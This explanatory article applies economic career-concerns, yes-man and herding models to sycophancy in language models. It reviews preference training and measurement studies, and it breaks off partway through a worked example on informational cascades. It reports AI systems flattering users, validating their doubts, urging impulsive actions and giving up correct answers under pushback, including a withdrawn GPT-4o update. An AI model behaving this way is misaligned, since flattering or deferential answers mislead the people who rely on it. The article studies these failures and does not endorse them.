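# Career-concerns and herding models applied to AI sycophancy

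## What are career concerns, and what is sycophancy in a language model?

In economics, career concerns are the incentives a person has because others are still forming an opinion of his or her ability. A junior analyst who wants a promotion works harder than the contract requires, and may also hesitate to tell the director that the director's favourite project will fail. In artificial intelligence, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to move its answers toward what the user seems to believe. The two look alike because in both cases an adviser's report shifts toward the opinion of the person judging the adviser. Economists have had mathematical models of the human case, along with remedies for it, for more than thirty years, but how much of that work applies to language models is an open question.

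### Principals, agents and evaluators

Economists describe delegated work as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it while knowing or doing things the principal cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this framework to groups of language models. It distinguishes hidden information (a seller knows that the used car is defective) from hidden action (an employer cannot observe effort). Its example of hidden action is a miner who finds gold with probability 2/3 when working hard and 1/3 when shirking. A find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a failure $500. On a flat wage the miner shirks, and the employer can expect at most $1,000. A bonus of $100 for each find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises expected profit to about $1,433.

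"Agent" in this sense means anyone who acts for someone else, whereas AI researchers often use the word for a model that plans and operates software tools. The main agent here is an adviser, whose job is to report. The evaluator is whoever judges the adviser: a boss, a labour market, a person paid to rate a model's answers, a user, or another model that scores those answers. The adviser has a private signal, which is information about the truth that the evaluator lacks.

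An evaluator starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before hearing the adviser, and revises it by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose employers think a new manager is equally likely to be talented or untalented, and that talented managers succeed with three projects in four and untalented ones with two in four. The overall probability of a success is ½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8. After a success, the probability that the manager is talented rises to (½ × ¾) ÷ (5/8) = 0.6, and after a failure it falls to (½ × ¼) ÷ (3/8) = 1/3. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these two probabilities average to the prior of ½, so employers who apply the rule correctly cannot expect in advance that their estimate will rise or fall on average.

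### Pay that follows a reputation

The miner needed a written bonus, but the economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers often do not, because a manager who shirks today will earn less later, once employers notice. Bengt Holmstrom modelled this idea in 1982 and published the model, with only minor technical corrections, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999).

In the model a manager's output in period t is

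y(t) = η + a(t) + ε(t),

where η is ability, a(t) is effort and ε(t) is luck. Neither the manager nor the employers know η. They share a prior about it, a bell curve with mean m(1) and precision h(1), precision being the inverse of the variance. Nobody can write a contract that depends on output, so employers pay in advance, and competition among them drives the wage to the output they expect: their current estimate of ability plus the effort they think the manager will supply.

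Employers cannot see effort, but Holmstrom assumes that they know the manager's utility function, meaning how the manager trades pay against toil. They can therefore work out the effort a*(t) that such a manager would choose, and subtract it. What remains, z(t) = y(t) − a*(t), is ability plus luck, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new estimate:

m(t+1) = [h(t) m(t) + h(ε) z(t)] ÷ [h(t) + h(ε)].

Here h(ε) is the precision of the luck term. The estimate is a weighted average of the old opinion and the latest result, and each result adds h(ε) to the precision of the opinion. One more unit of output today thus raises the wage in every later period s by h(ε)/h(s). The manager works up to the point where the cost of a little more effort equals the sum of those later gains, each discounted by a factor β per period:

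g′(a*(t)) = Σ β^(s−t) h(ε)/h(s), summed over all s > t,

with g the cost of effort and g′ its slope.

The manager works to push the estimate up, yet in equilibrium the estimate is no higher on average than the truth. If employers expect an effort of 2 and see an output of 10, they attribute 8 to ability and luck. If the manager cuts effort to 1, output falls to 9, and employers, still subtracting 2, attribute only 7 to ability and luck. In Holmstrom's words the manager "cannot fool the market", but has to keep up the expected effort, as in a rat race, because anything less would look like a lack of talent. Effort is highest early in a career, when one result changes the estimate a lot, and falls as the record grows. Fama's claim holds in the special case where ability keeps changing, so that there is always something left to learn, output is linear in ability and effort, and the manager is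 risk-neutral and does not discount the future. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

The second half of Holmstrom's paper is closer to advice than the effort model is, because the manager has a private signal. A project gains or loses one unit. Only the manager knows s, the chance of success if he is talented; without talent the chance is one half. The owners want him to invest whenever s is above one half. Suppose employers assume that he does, and that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Managers who invest then have an average s of ¾, which gives the worked example's estimates of talent, 0.6 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. A manager whose s is barely above one half is about equally likely to succeed or fail, so if he invests, the estimate of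 his talent will average about 0.47. If he says there was nothing worth doing, it stays at 0.5. He will therefore invest only if s is above ¾. Employers who understand this assume a higher average s among managers who invest, which raises the threshold again. Holmstrom shows that this process stops only when nobody invests, so the managers' information goes unused even though the employers reason correctly.

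Later economists applied the same incentive to advisers. In Prendergast's 1993 yes-man model, a supervisor judges a worker by how close the worker's report is to the supervisor's own opinion. In models of reputational cheap talk, an expert gives advice and cares only about what the evaluator will then believe about the expert's ability.

### How a language model comes to have an evaluator

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning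 from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Preference training accounts for part of that difference. Lambert describes the classic method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the base model on good examples of questions and answers so that it responds in that format. Next they collect comparisons in which people say which of two answers is better, and they train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts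 the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and use the comparisons to adjust the weights directly.

Preference training is now only one of several training stages. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the result, so the reward on those tasks depends on correctness rather than a rater's taste. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company's reward signals are meant to measure.

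The rater, or the reward model standing in for the rater, corresponds to the evaluator in the economic models, and the score corresponds to the wage. The analogy is loose, because a manager receives the wage and wants more of it, whereas the score only determines how the algorithm changes the weights. Also, the user who talks to the finished model is usually not the person who rated it. If raters reward agreement, a model may keep agreeing with people whose opinion of it has no consequences.

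### What the word sycophancy covers

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Most AI researchers have dropped the motive and use the word for a pattern in what models write, but they disagree on which pattern. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they study by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. The table gives a typical behaviour for each combination and the number of papers that studied it. One paper can count in several cells.

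| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position that can be checked | Abandons a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Position that is a matter of opinion | Adopts the user's moral or political stance (30) | Selects evidence that favours the user's leaning (16) |
| The user's traits | Praises mediocre work (12) | Lowers its standards for the user (1) |
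| The user's emotions | Endorses a feeling whether or not it is warranted (11) | Withholds feedback that might hurt (5) |

The differences affect how models rank. Of the models tested, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and the least on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers under review. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and 88.7% that preference training is its primary cause. But they diverged widely when rating 24 concrete behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the highest average rating to a model that changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after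 the user pushes back. Deference to a position scored about the same whether open or subtle (1.13 and 1.20), while subtle deference to the person scored close to neutral, at 0.14.

The best-known public case falls mostly in the lower half of the table. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", and the company added in a longer account that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

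The discussion below leaves out praise and warmth because the economic models concern reports about some fact or prospect. These models correspond to the upper half of the table, where the substance of an answer shifts toward a view the user has stated. Such a shift can be justified, since a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model asked a question with two possible answers gives the first a probability of 90%, and the user, who is right on such questions 60% of the time, favours the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first answer should fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Sycophancy here means a shift toward the user's view beyond what that view is worth as evidence, such as a drop to 40% in this example. *BASIL* (Atwell and colleagues, 2025) presents a measurement framework based on the same distinction between justified and excessive shifts. The weak point of this approach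 is that it depends on the user's reliability, which nobody knows exactly outside a constructed example.

Counting changed answers is easier but can badly mislead. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) presented several models with contrary claims, attributed sometimes to the user and sometimes to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim in 21% of cases and the trustworthy source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Opus looks far better if only the user's claims are counted, but in half of the cases the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Some of Opus's apparent independence is therefore a failure to correct its own mistakes.

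### An agent without fixed goals

Holmstrom's employers could allow for the manager's effort because they knew what the manager wanted. Later models of advice similarly assume that the adviser has a fixed utility function, a stable ranking of outcomes that explains the adviser's choices in every context. Only the adviser's reports change with the audience. It is doubtful that a language model has such a stable ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats stable preferences as a restriction that researchers must test, since nothing in the architecture guarantees them. For example, a model with stable preferences that is indifferent between two options should choose each half the time, regardless of which is labeled "A".

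Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two openly available models choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate a utility score for each task. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. The characters shared some of the internal machinery that represents preferences, but the researchers found no clear sign of one persistent set of preferences. This is indirect evidence about sycophancy, because they varied the model's character rather than the user's opinions. But a user's opinions also reach the model as text in the prompt, and they may alter what the model in effect prefers as well as what it reports.

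An adviser with career concerns should behave differently when the boss cannot see the advice. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The score depended on factual accuracy in both conditions. The user's false belief biased the answers by a similar amount in each. This is evidence against the idea that the model seeks the user's approval in the moment. It is still possible that the stable objective belongs to the training process, and that the model has kept habits that scored well there without having any goal of its own that they serve.

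## Why would a rational adviser tell evaluators what they already believe?

Economists have two main answers, and which one applies depends on whether the evaluator ever learns the truth. If the evaluator never learns it, they can check the advice only against their own opinion, so an adviser who wants a good assessment does well to match that opinion. Under outcome verification, the evaluator learns the truth afterwards and judges the adviser against it, so the adviser wants to turn out right. This only partly cures flattery, because an adviser whose private signal contradicts a well-founded belief has reason to suspect that the signal is wrong, and may report the belief instead.

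### Pay for agreeing with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to exert effort but has to rely on a supervisor's subjective judgement of the work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic structure. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value of a design parameter. A worker can study the question, and the harder he works, the more precise his private signal becomes. The boss also has a rougher estimate of her own. If these two estimates are all anyone will ever know about the number, the firm can judge the worker's diligence only by how close his estimate is to the boss's, so it pays him for closeness. This is reasonable as long as the two estimates are independent, because a careful estimate will on average be closer to the boss's than a careless one.

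The problem arises when the worker can learn something about the supervisor's opinion. Suppose nobody has any prior idea of the true value. The worker's signal is 10, with an error variance of 1, and the supervisor's opinion has an error variance of 4. Remarks in meetings have given the worker a noisy signal of that opinion, which is 4, with a further error variance of 1. All the errors are normal and independent, and the wage falls with the squared distance between the worker's report and the supervisor's opinion.

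As in Holmstrom's model, the best estimate weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance. As evidence about the truth, the glimpse has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, since it contains both the supervisor's error and the worker's error in reading her. So

best estimate of the truth = (10 × 1 + 4 × 1/5) ÷ (1 + 1/5) = 9.

But the wage depends on the supervisor's opinion. As evidence about that opinion, the worker's own signal has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and the glimpse has a variance of only 1. So

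best estimate of the supervisor's opinion = (10 × 1/5 + 4 × 1) ÷ (1/5 + 1) = 5.

The worker believes the truth is about 9 but reports 5, because 5 gives him the highest expected wage. Without the glimpse of the supervisor's opinion, his best guess at it would have been his own signal, so he would have reported 10 under the same pay scheme.

A supervisor who understands all this can recover only a little of the lost information. She knows her own opinion, and she knows that the report gives one-sixth of its weight to the worker's signal and five-sixths to his glimpse of her opinion, but she does not know by how much he misread it. When she works backwards to the signal, she multiplies that misreading by five, so the signal she recovers has an error variance of 26 instead of 1. Combining it with her own opinion gives an estimate with a variance of about 3.5, compared with 4 if she had never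 asked and 0.8 if the worker had simply passed on his signal.

The glimpse also undermines the purpose of the scheme, which was to make the worker study the problem. Suppose extra effort cuts the error variance of his signal from 2 to 1. Without a glimpse, this reduces the expected squared gap between his report and the boss's opinion from 6 to 5. With a glimpse, it reduces the gap only from about 0.86 to 0.83, so he gains almost nothing from further study. He would do better to spend his time finding out what the boss thinks. Overcoming Bias points out that this is a waste for a boss who wants a good estimate.

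In the example, a flat wage would remove the worker's reason to shade the report, but also the reason to work. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to keep its workers honest by giving up incentive contracts. In this model the desire to conform causes inefficiency even when workers are indifferent to risk, whereas economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. Prendergast also concludes that firms are likely to centralise decisions more than they would if nobody wanted to conform. Judging by the numbers above, one reason may be that a supervisor who consults a yes-man is hardly better informed than one who decides alone, so she gains less from involving the people below her.

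A post on Overcoming Bias objects that the model gets bosses' behaviour wrong. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide her opinion until the last moment and try to stop employees from comparing notes, but bosses surrounded by yes-men typically make their views plain. The post suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* similarly lists the creation of yes-men among the problems that arise if a firm monitors its supervisors' decisions directly. The objection is a good one, but it concerns the boss's motives and leaves the worker's incentive intact. If the boss announces her opinion, the worker knows exactly what it is, and in the example he would then repeat it exactly.

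### When the truth comes out later

In many professions, someone eventually checks the advice against the outcome. An investor, for example, can compare an analyst's view of a stock with the stock's later returns. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert in this position. The expert receives a private signal about the state of the world and sends a message to an evaluator, who later observes the state, compares it with the message and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The expert has no stake in the decision that follows and wants only the best possible reputation. In the basic version, neither the expert nor the evaluator knows the expert's ability.

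The simplest case has two possible states, high and low, and two possible signals. An expert of ability t receives a signal that points to the true state with probability (1 + t)/2, so the signal is no better than a coin toss when t = 0 and always right when t = 1. Let E be the expected ability, so that the signal's average accuracy is (1 + E)/2, and let q be the prior probability of the high state.

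Suppose the evaluator expects the expert to be honest. A report that turns out correct then raises the evaluator's estimate of ability, and one that turns out wrong lowers it. The expert therefore does best to name whichever state he himself now considers more likely. If his signal was low, Bayes' rule puts the odds of high against low at

q(1 − E) to (1 − q)(1 + E).

He will honestly report "low" only if the first of these numbers is no larger than the second, which simplifies to q ≤ (1 + E)/2. The same reasoning for a high signal gives q ≥ (1 − E)/2. Honest reporting can therefore be an equilibrium only if

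(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2.

In words, the prior must not favour either state more strongly than an average expert's signal deserves.

To see what happens outside this range, let ability be 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. Then E is 0.4, the average signal is right 70% of the time, and honesty requires a prior between 0.3 and 0.7. Let the prior be 0.8 and the signal low. The probability of the high state falls from 80% to about 63%, so the expert still thinks "high" is the better bet. An evaluator who expects honesty will put the probability of high ability at 0.64 after a correct report and 0.17 after a wrong one. The expert's expected reputation is therefore

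- for honestly reporting "low": 0.37 × 0.64 + 0.63 × 0.17 ≈ 0.34;
- for conforming and reporting "high": 0.63 × 0.64 + 0.37 × 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

The honest figure of 0.34 is a fair assessment. When the high state is so likely, able experts rarely receive a low signal, so receiving one is evidence against the expert's ability. An expert who conforms hides that evidence.

Telling evaluators what they already believe works only while they take the report at face value. An evaluator who understands the incentive will ignore the report, and the expert's reputation will stay at 0.5 whatever happens. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no other outcome is possible outside the honest range. As in Holmstrom's model, where managers hold back good projects, the evaluator loses the expert's information but is not fooled on average.

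How much this matters depends on what the information is for. A client who only wants to know which state is more likely loses nothing in this example, because a single low signal would not have changed the answer. But two independent low signals would have lowered the probability of the high state to about 42%, and two experts who held them would each keep quiet. Inside the range, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. There is always an equilibrium in which the expert's messages mean nothing and the evaluator rightly ignores them, and a mixed one in which an expert with an unwelcome signal reports it only some of the time.

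### Why richer signals make honesty harder

An expert with two possible signals can report only the truth or its opposite. Because the opposite is such a large lie, a slight change in the prior usually doesn't make lying worthwhile. But most real evidence varies in strength, and an expert with a continuous signal can shade it slightly. Honesty then requires the marginal gain from shading to be exactly zero at every signal the expert might receive. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this is impossible outside exceptional cases. The evaluator judges ability from the claimed signal and the state together, so the expert can expect some claims to make a better impression than others. Even if the expected impressions balanced exactly, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in how the expert values reputation would upset the balance.

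The same two economists work through a convenient special case in a companion paper, *Professional advice* (2006). The signal lies between −1 and 1, with its sign giving the direction and its size the strength. If the evaluator infers from the message that the signal was m, and the state turns out to be x, the expert's payoff can take the form

mx ÷ (1 + mxE),

where zero means no change in reputation. Suppose that there are two equally likely states, −1 and 1, that E is again 0.4, and that the expert has received the strongest possible signal, m = 1. He expects to be right 70% of the time. If he reports the signal honestly, he gets 0.71 when he is right and −1.67 when he is wrong, which averages out at zero. If he claims a signal of about 0.52, he gets 0.43 or −0.66, an average of about 0.10, and no other claim does better. A confident mistake costs so much more than a confident success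 earns that he would like to pass off the strongest possible evidence as evidence of about half that strength.

The expert has a similar incentive when he estimates a quantity that everybody expects to lie near some value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if this shared expectation is symmetric around a single peak, an expert whom the evaluator believes to be honest always wants to report a signal closer to the peak than the one he received. With normal distributions, he does best to claim that his signal equaled his own best estimate. Suppose everyone expects a value of 100, the expert's signal is 110, and the two are equally precise. His best estimate is 105, so he claims to have seen 105. A client who trusts him averages this with the general expectation and arrives at 102.5, counting the general expectation twice.

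A client who knows that the expert shades his advice will correct for it, which gives the expert a reason to shade differently, and so on. In the model in *Professional advice*, this process leaves at most two meaningful messages. The expert can convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, and if the prior is concentrated enough on one state, he cannot convey even the direction. The client's belief after hearing such a message is correct on average, but less precise than the expert's.

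Career concerns by themselves do not always push an adviser toward agreement. Experts can be fully honest if every signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because only the value they saw then has any chance of being exactly right. They can also be honest if all states are equally likely beforehand, because there is then no favored state to lean toward. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their own ability still shade their signals toward the prior, but abler experts do so less. If the evaluator expects these experts to report their best estimate instead of the raw signal, they want to exaggerate, because able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

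### Leaning toward the truth or toward the evaluator

In the examples so far, the expert and evaluator share a prior, so an expert who leans toward what is probably true also leans toward what the evaluator thinks. To separate the two, suppose the evaluator gives the high state a probability of 80%, but the expert knows the public evidence supports only 50%. The expert then receives a low signal, which leaves him 70% confident that the state is low. The other numbers are as before, and the evaluator still expects the expert to be honest.

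If the evaluator will later observe the state, the expert's expected reputation is 0.50 for reporting "low" and 0.31 for reporting "high". He therefore reports "low", contradicting the evaluator, because he expects to be proved right.

An evaluator who will never observe the true state can judge an expert only by how plausible the report sounds. If the evaluator thinks the high state is 80% likely, they expect a high-ability expert to say "high" 74% of the time and a low-ability expert to say it 50% of the time. Hearing "high" therefore raises the evaluator's estimate that the expert has high ability from 0.50 to 0.60, and hearing "low" lowers it to 0.34. These figures depend only on the evaluator's beliefs, so an expert who wants to appear able says "high" even when his own information points to the low state.

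| Does the evaluator learn the truth? | Is the evaluator's 80% well founded? | Expected reputation for "low" | Expected reputation for "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Yes | No, the evidence supports 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| No | Yes or no | 0.34 | 0.60 |

When outcomes are verified, the adviser leans toward what is probably true on the public evidence; otherwise he leans toward the evaluator's opinion, even when it is wrong. The yes-man model belongs with the last row of the table because its worker, like the expert in that row, tries to match the evaluator's opinion, though he is motivated by a wage contract rather than reputation.

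Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply the last row to the news. A reader who does not know how good a newspaper is will rate it more highly when its stories fit what the reader already expected. This is rational, because accurate newspapers print plausible stories more often than inaccurate ones. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their stories toward their readers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off. In the model, newspapers slant less when readers receive independent evidence about what happened. Similarly, in the example above, if the expert cannot tell in advance whether the evaluator will learn the truth, honesty becomes the better policy once the chance of discovery exceeds about 57%.

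Sometimes the advice itself affects whether evaluators can find out if it was right. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky action, whose success or failure everyone sees, or a safe action, whose outcome reveals nothing. The expert recommends the risky action only if the private signal is favourable enough. Under certain conditions, experts with better reputations require a more favourable signal and so recommend the risky action less often. The main condition is that, when an expert's reputation is already high, the public learns more from a failure than from a success. The result fits the common intuition that a famous adviser has more to lose, but the mathematics needs some caution because in one passage the outcome reveals nothing about ability once the recommendation is known, while the result relies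 on failures revealing a good deal.

All of these advisers want to look well informed. In a model Stephen Morris published in 2001, the adviser instead wants to look unbiased. An adviser with no hidden agenda may then avoid saying something true because a biased adviser would say it too. For example, an analyst whom clients suspect of favouring a company may hesitate to recommend its shares even when they are cheap. This motive pushes advisers away from what a biased adviser would be expected to say, and only by coincidence toward what the evaluator already believes. An adviser who wants to look both well informed and unbiased could feel pressure in opposite directions.

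### A test with coloured balls

These models are hard to test on working professionals. Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that an expert's reports will be correct on average and will already reflect everything the public knows. They also predict that the expert's private information will still help to forecast the outcome, because the report leaves some of it out. Testing this last prediction requires the private information, which researchers rarely have.

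Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved the problem by creating the private information in a laboratory. They used urns filled with balls that had a shell and a core, each either blue or orange. The core was the state of the world and the shell was the signal. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, half of the shells were blue and half orange, regardless of the core. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn. One participant, the reporter, decided what to say about a ball's shell. Another, the evaluator, then saw the report and the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose in proportion to that estimate, and the evaluator earned more for accurate estimates.

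The main experiment involved 94 people, who kept the same role for 64 rounds and were randomly paired in each. In half of the rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in the other half 80% were. This design corresponds to the two-signal model with an ability of 0 or 1, so E is one half and honesty can be an equilibrium only up to a prior of 0.75. The model therefore predicts that honesty can be an equilibrium at 60% but not at 80%. After seeing an orange shell, a reporter should put the chance of a blue core at 33% when the prior is 60%, and at 57% when it is 80%.

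Among experienced participants, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% condition and 37% of the time in the 80% condition. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but smaller than the theory would suggest. Honesty in the 60% condition was also low, although a standard model of people who reason only a few steps ahead predicts honesty there too. About 41% of the reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, 30% were mostly honest in both, even where it cost them money, and only 15% switched from honesty to misreporting as the theory predicts.

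To keep the task simple, Meloso and colleagues required reporters to tell the truth about a blue shell and let them lie only about an orange one. Every lie, even one told out of confusion, counted as a lean toward the more likely colour. So the 12-point difference between the conditions is better evidence for the theory than the amount of misreporting in either one.

The evaluators did worse than the reporters. A blue report was less trustworthy in the 80% condition, so they should have drawn weaker conclusions there from whether it matched the core, but they drew stronger ones. When a blue report was wrong, their average estimate that the urn was informative was 35% in the 60% condition and 30% in the 80% condition. Given how the reporters actually behaved, the correct figures were 40% and 44%. The evaluators seem to have treated a wrong report as a sign of dishonesty, although many of the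 correct reports were equally dishonest. This mistake reduced the benefit of lying compared with what it would have been against perfect evaluators. Misreporting still raised the expected estimate by about 10 percentage points in the 80% condition, while honesty was better by only about 2 points in the 60% condition.

Two further treatments replaced the human evaluators with computers. In the first, with 47 new participants, the computer treated every reporter as honest and applied Bayes' rule correctly. The share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points in the 60% condition, to about two in three, and did not change significantly in the 80% condition. In the second, with another 48 participants, the computer started with no assumption about the reporters' honesty and learned from experience. Reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. They misreported so often in the early rounds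 that the computer never learned to treat them as honest, which kept the reward for honesty small. Trusting reporters can therefore make them more honest, and so justify the trust, but only where the prior is uncertain enough for honesty to be rewarded.

All of these treatments revealed the core to the evaluator, so they test reputational cheap talk with outcome verification. They do not test the yes-man model or the case in which an adviser knows the evaluator is wrong.

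### An evaluator who has to choose

The models so far reward an adviser directly for the evaluator's opinion of him. Often that opinion matters only because the evaluator must then pick someone, and this difference can change the result. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge hears two speakers at the same time, an expert who knows the true state, which is a number between −1 and 1, and a quack who knows nothing. Each speaker wants to be selected, and the judge wants to select the expert. She never learns the truth, but she has a private signal that lies within some margin of it, so any claim further than that from her signal must be false. Neither speaker can see the signal.

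Suppose that all states are equally likely, the margin is 0.5 and the expert is honest. A quack who claims 0 passes the judge's test half the time, while one who claims 1 passes only a quarter of the time, because fewer of the judge's possible signals are close to a claim at the end of the range. If the judge tosses a coin whenever both claims pass, the quack prefers moderate claims, which again pulls advice toward what is expected.

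Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge can remove the quack's incentive to moderate his claims by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims. In one version of the rule, she picks a claim of 1 over a less extreme rival about 83% of the time when both pass. In equilibrium, the quack's claims are then spread as evenly over the range as the true states are. The expert tells the truth, since a false claim can only lower his chance of being selected. With these numbers, the judge identifies the truth with certainty about 58% of the time and selects the expert about 79% of the time. No other way of organising the exchange, including a longer debate or a rule she commits to in advance, gives her a better chance of finding the expert.

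An adviser can therefore be honest even if the evaluator never learns the truth, provided that she has some independent information that the advisers cannot see and uses it correctly. Using it correctly is demanding, because when both claims pass her check she has no reason to prefer either, yet the equilibrium depends on her breaking such ties in exactly the right proportions. The model also has equilibria in which both advisers talk nonsense and she picks at random. The quack's even-handedness depends on the basic version's simple assumptions. If some states are more common than others, or if the evaluator already suspects which adviser is the expert, the expert can still be honest, but the quack goes back to favouring claims that she is likely to find plausible.

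In Hörner and Onuchic's leading application, a rater compares the answers of two chatbots. One has the information needed to answer, while the other can only produce something that sounds right. In equilibrium, all false answers come from the uninformed chatbot, and in extended versions of the model these answers can shift toward what the rater already finds likely. The paper does not test these theoretical predictions on data from actual chatbots.

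## Why would a rational adviser copy other advisers?

Advisers often speak in turn, so a later one knows what an earlier one said before giving his own advice. Economists give two reasons why he might repeat it and ignore his own private signal. In reputational herding, he copies because agreeing makes him look competent to the evaluator. In statistical herding, he copies because the earlier choice carries information about the truth, and he would do so even if nobody were judging him. The behaviour can look identical, but only reputational herding comes from career concerns.

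### Two managers and one project

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may imitate one another's investments. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through a simplified version. Two managers, A and B, are each either able or unable, and neither knows which. Each receives a good or bad signal about the same kind of project. An able manager's signal tends to be right, while an unable manager's is random. A publicly decides whether to invest, then B decides, and then everyone learns whether the project made or lost money. The market then revises its opinion of both managers, who care only about that opinion.

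The key assumption is that able managers receive identical signals. Those signals can still be wrong, because some events mislead all able managers at once. Unable managers receive unrelated noise. Two managers with conflicting signals therefore cannot both be able.

Suppose each manager is able with probability one half, the project is equally likely to gain or lose, and an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time. On average, a manager's signal is then right 65% of the time. A has nobody to copy. His expected reputation is 0.50 if he follows his signal and 0.40 if he goes against it. He therefore follows it, and B can infer A's signal from A's choice.

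Now let A invest and let B receive a bad signal. As evidence about the project, the two signals cancel, and B puts the chance of a gain at 50%. If the market takes B's choice at face value, his reputation afterwards will be one of these four numbers:

| B's choice | B turns out right | B turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, like A | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Declines, unlike A | 0.53 | 0.13 |

B is as likely to be right as wrong whatever he does, so he invests, because investing gives him an average of about 0.56 and declining gives him 0.33. Failing together with A does little harm to his reputation, since the same unforeseeable event could have misled two able managers, an effect economists call sharing the blame.

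With these numbers, a lone success leaves B at 0.53 and a shared failure at 0.46. The order reverses once able managers are right less than 75% of the time, and then it is, as John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936, "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". If able managers are right 60% of the time, for example, a shared failure leaves B at 0.57 and a lone success at 0.40, because agreement is then better evidence of ability than success is.

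As in the models of a single expert, a market that understands the incentive will ignore B's choice, and the owners lose his information. The mathematics proves only that this information is lost. Investing doesn't directly affect B's own payoff, so, as Moreno de Barreda points out, there is also an equilibrium in which B does the opposite of A whatever his signal. Scharfstein and Stein get imitation by assuming that managers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the owners.

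### Copying because others may know something

In models of statistical herding, people can rationally copy each other even though they have no boss to impress. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first signal, sees that it cancels her own, and chooses A because of the 51%. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have inferred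 it and chosen B, as would everyone after. Banerjee calls this harm to those who choose later a herd externality.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analysed a similar queue, in which each person adopts or rejects something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person adopts it if it seems more likely to be good than bad, and tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely. Suppose every private signal is right 70% of the time.

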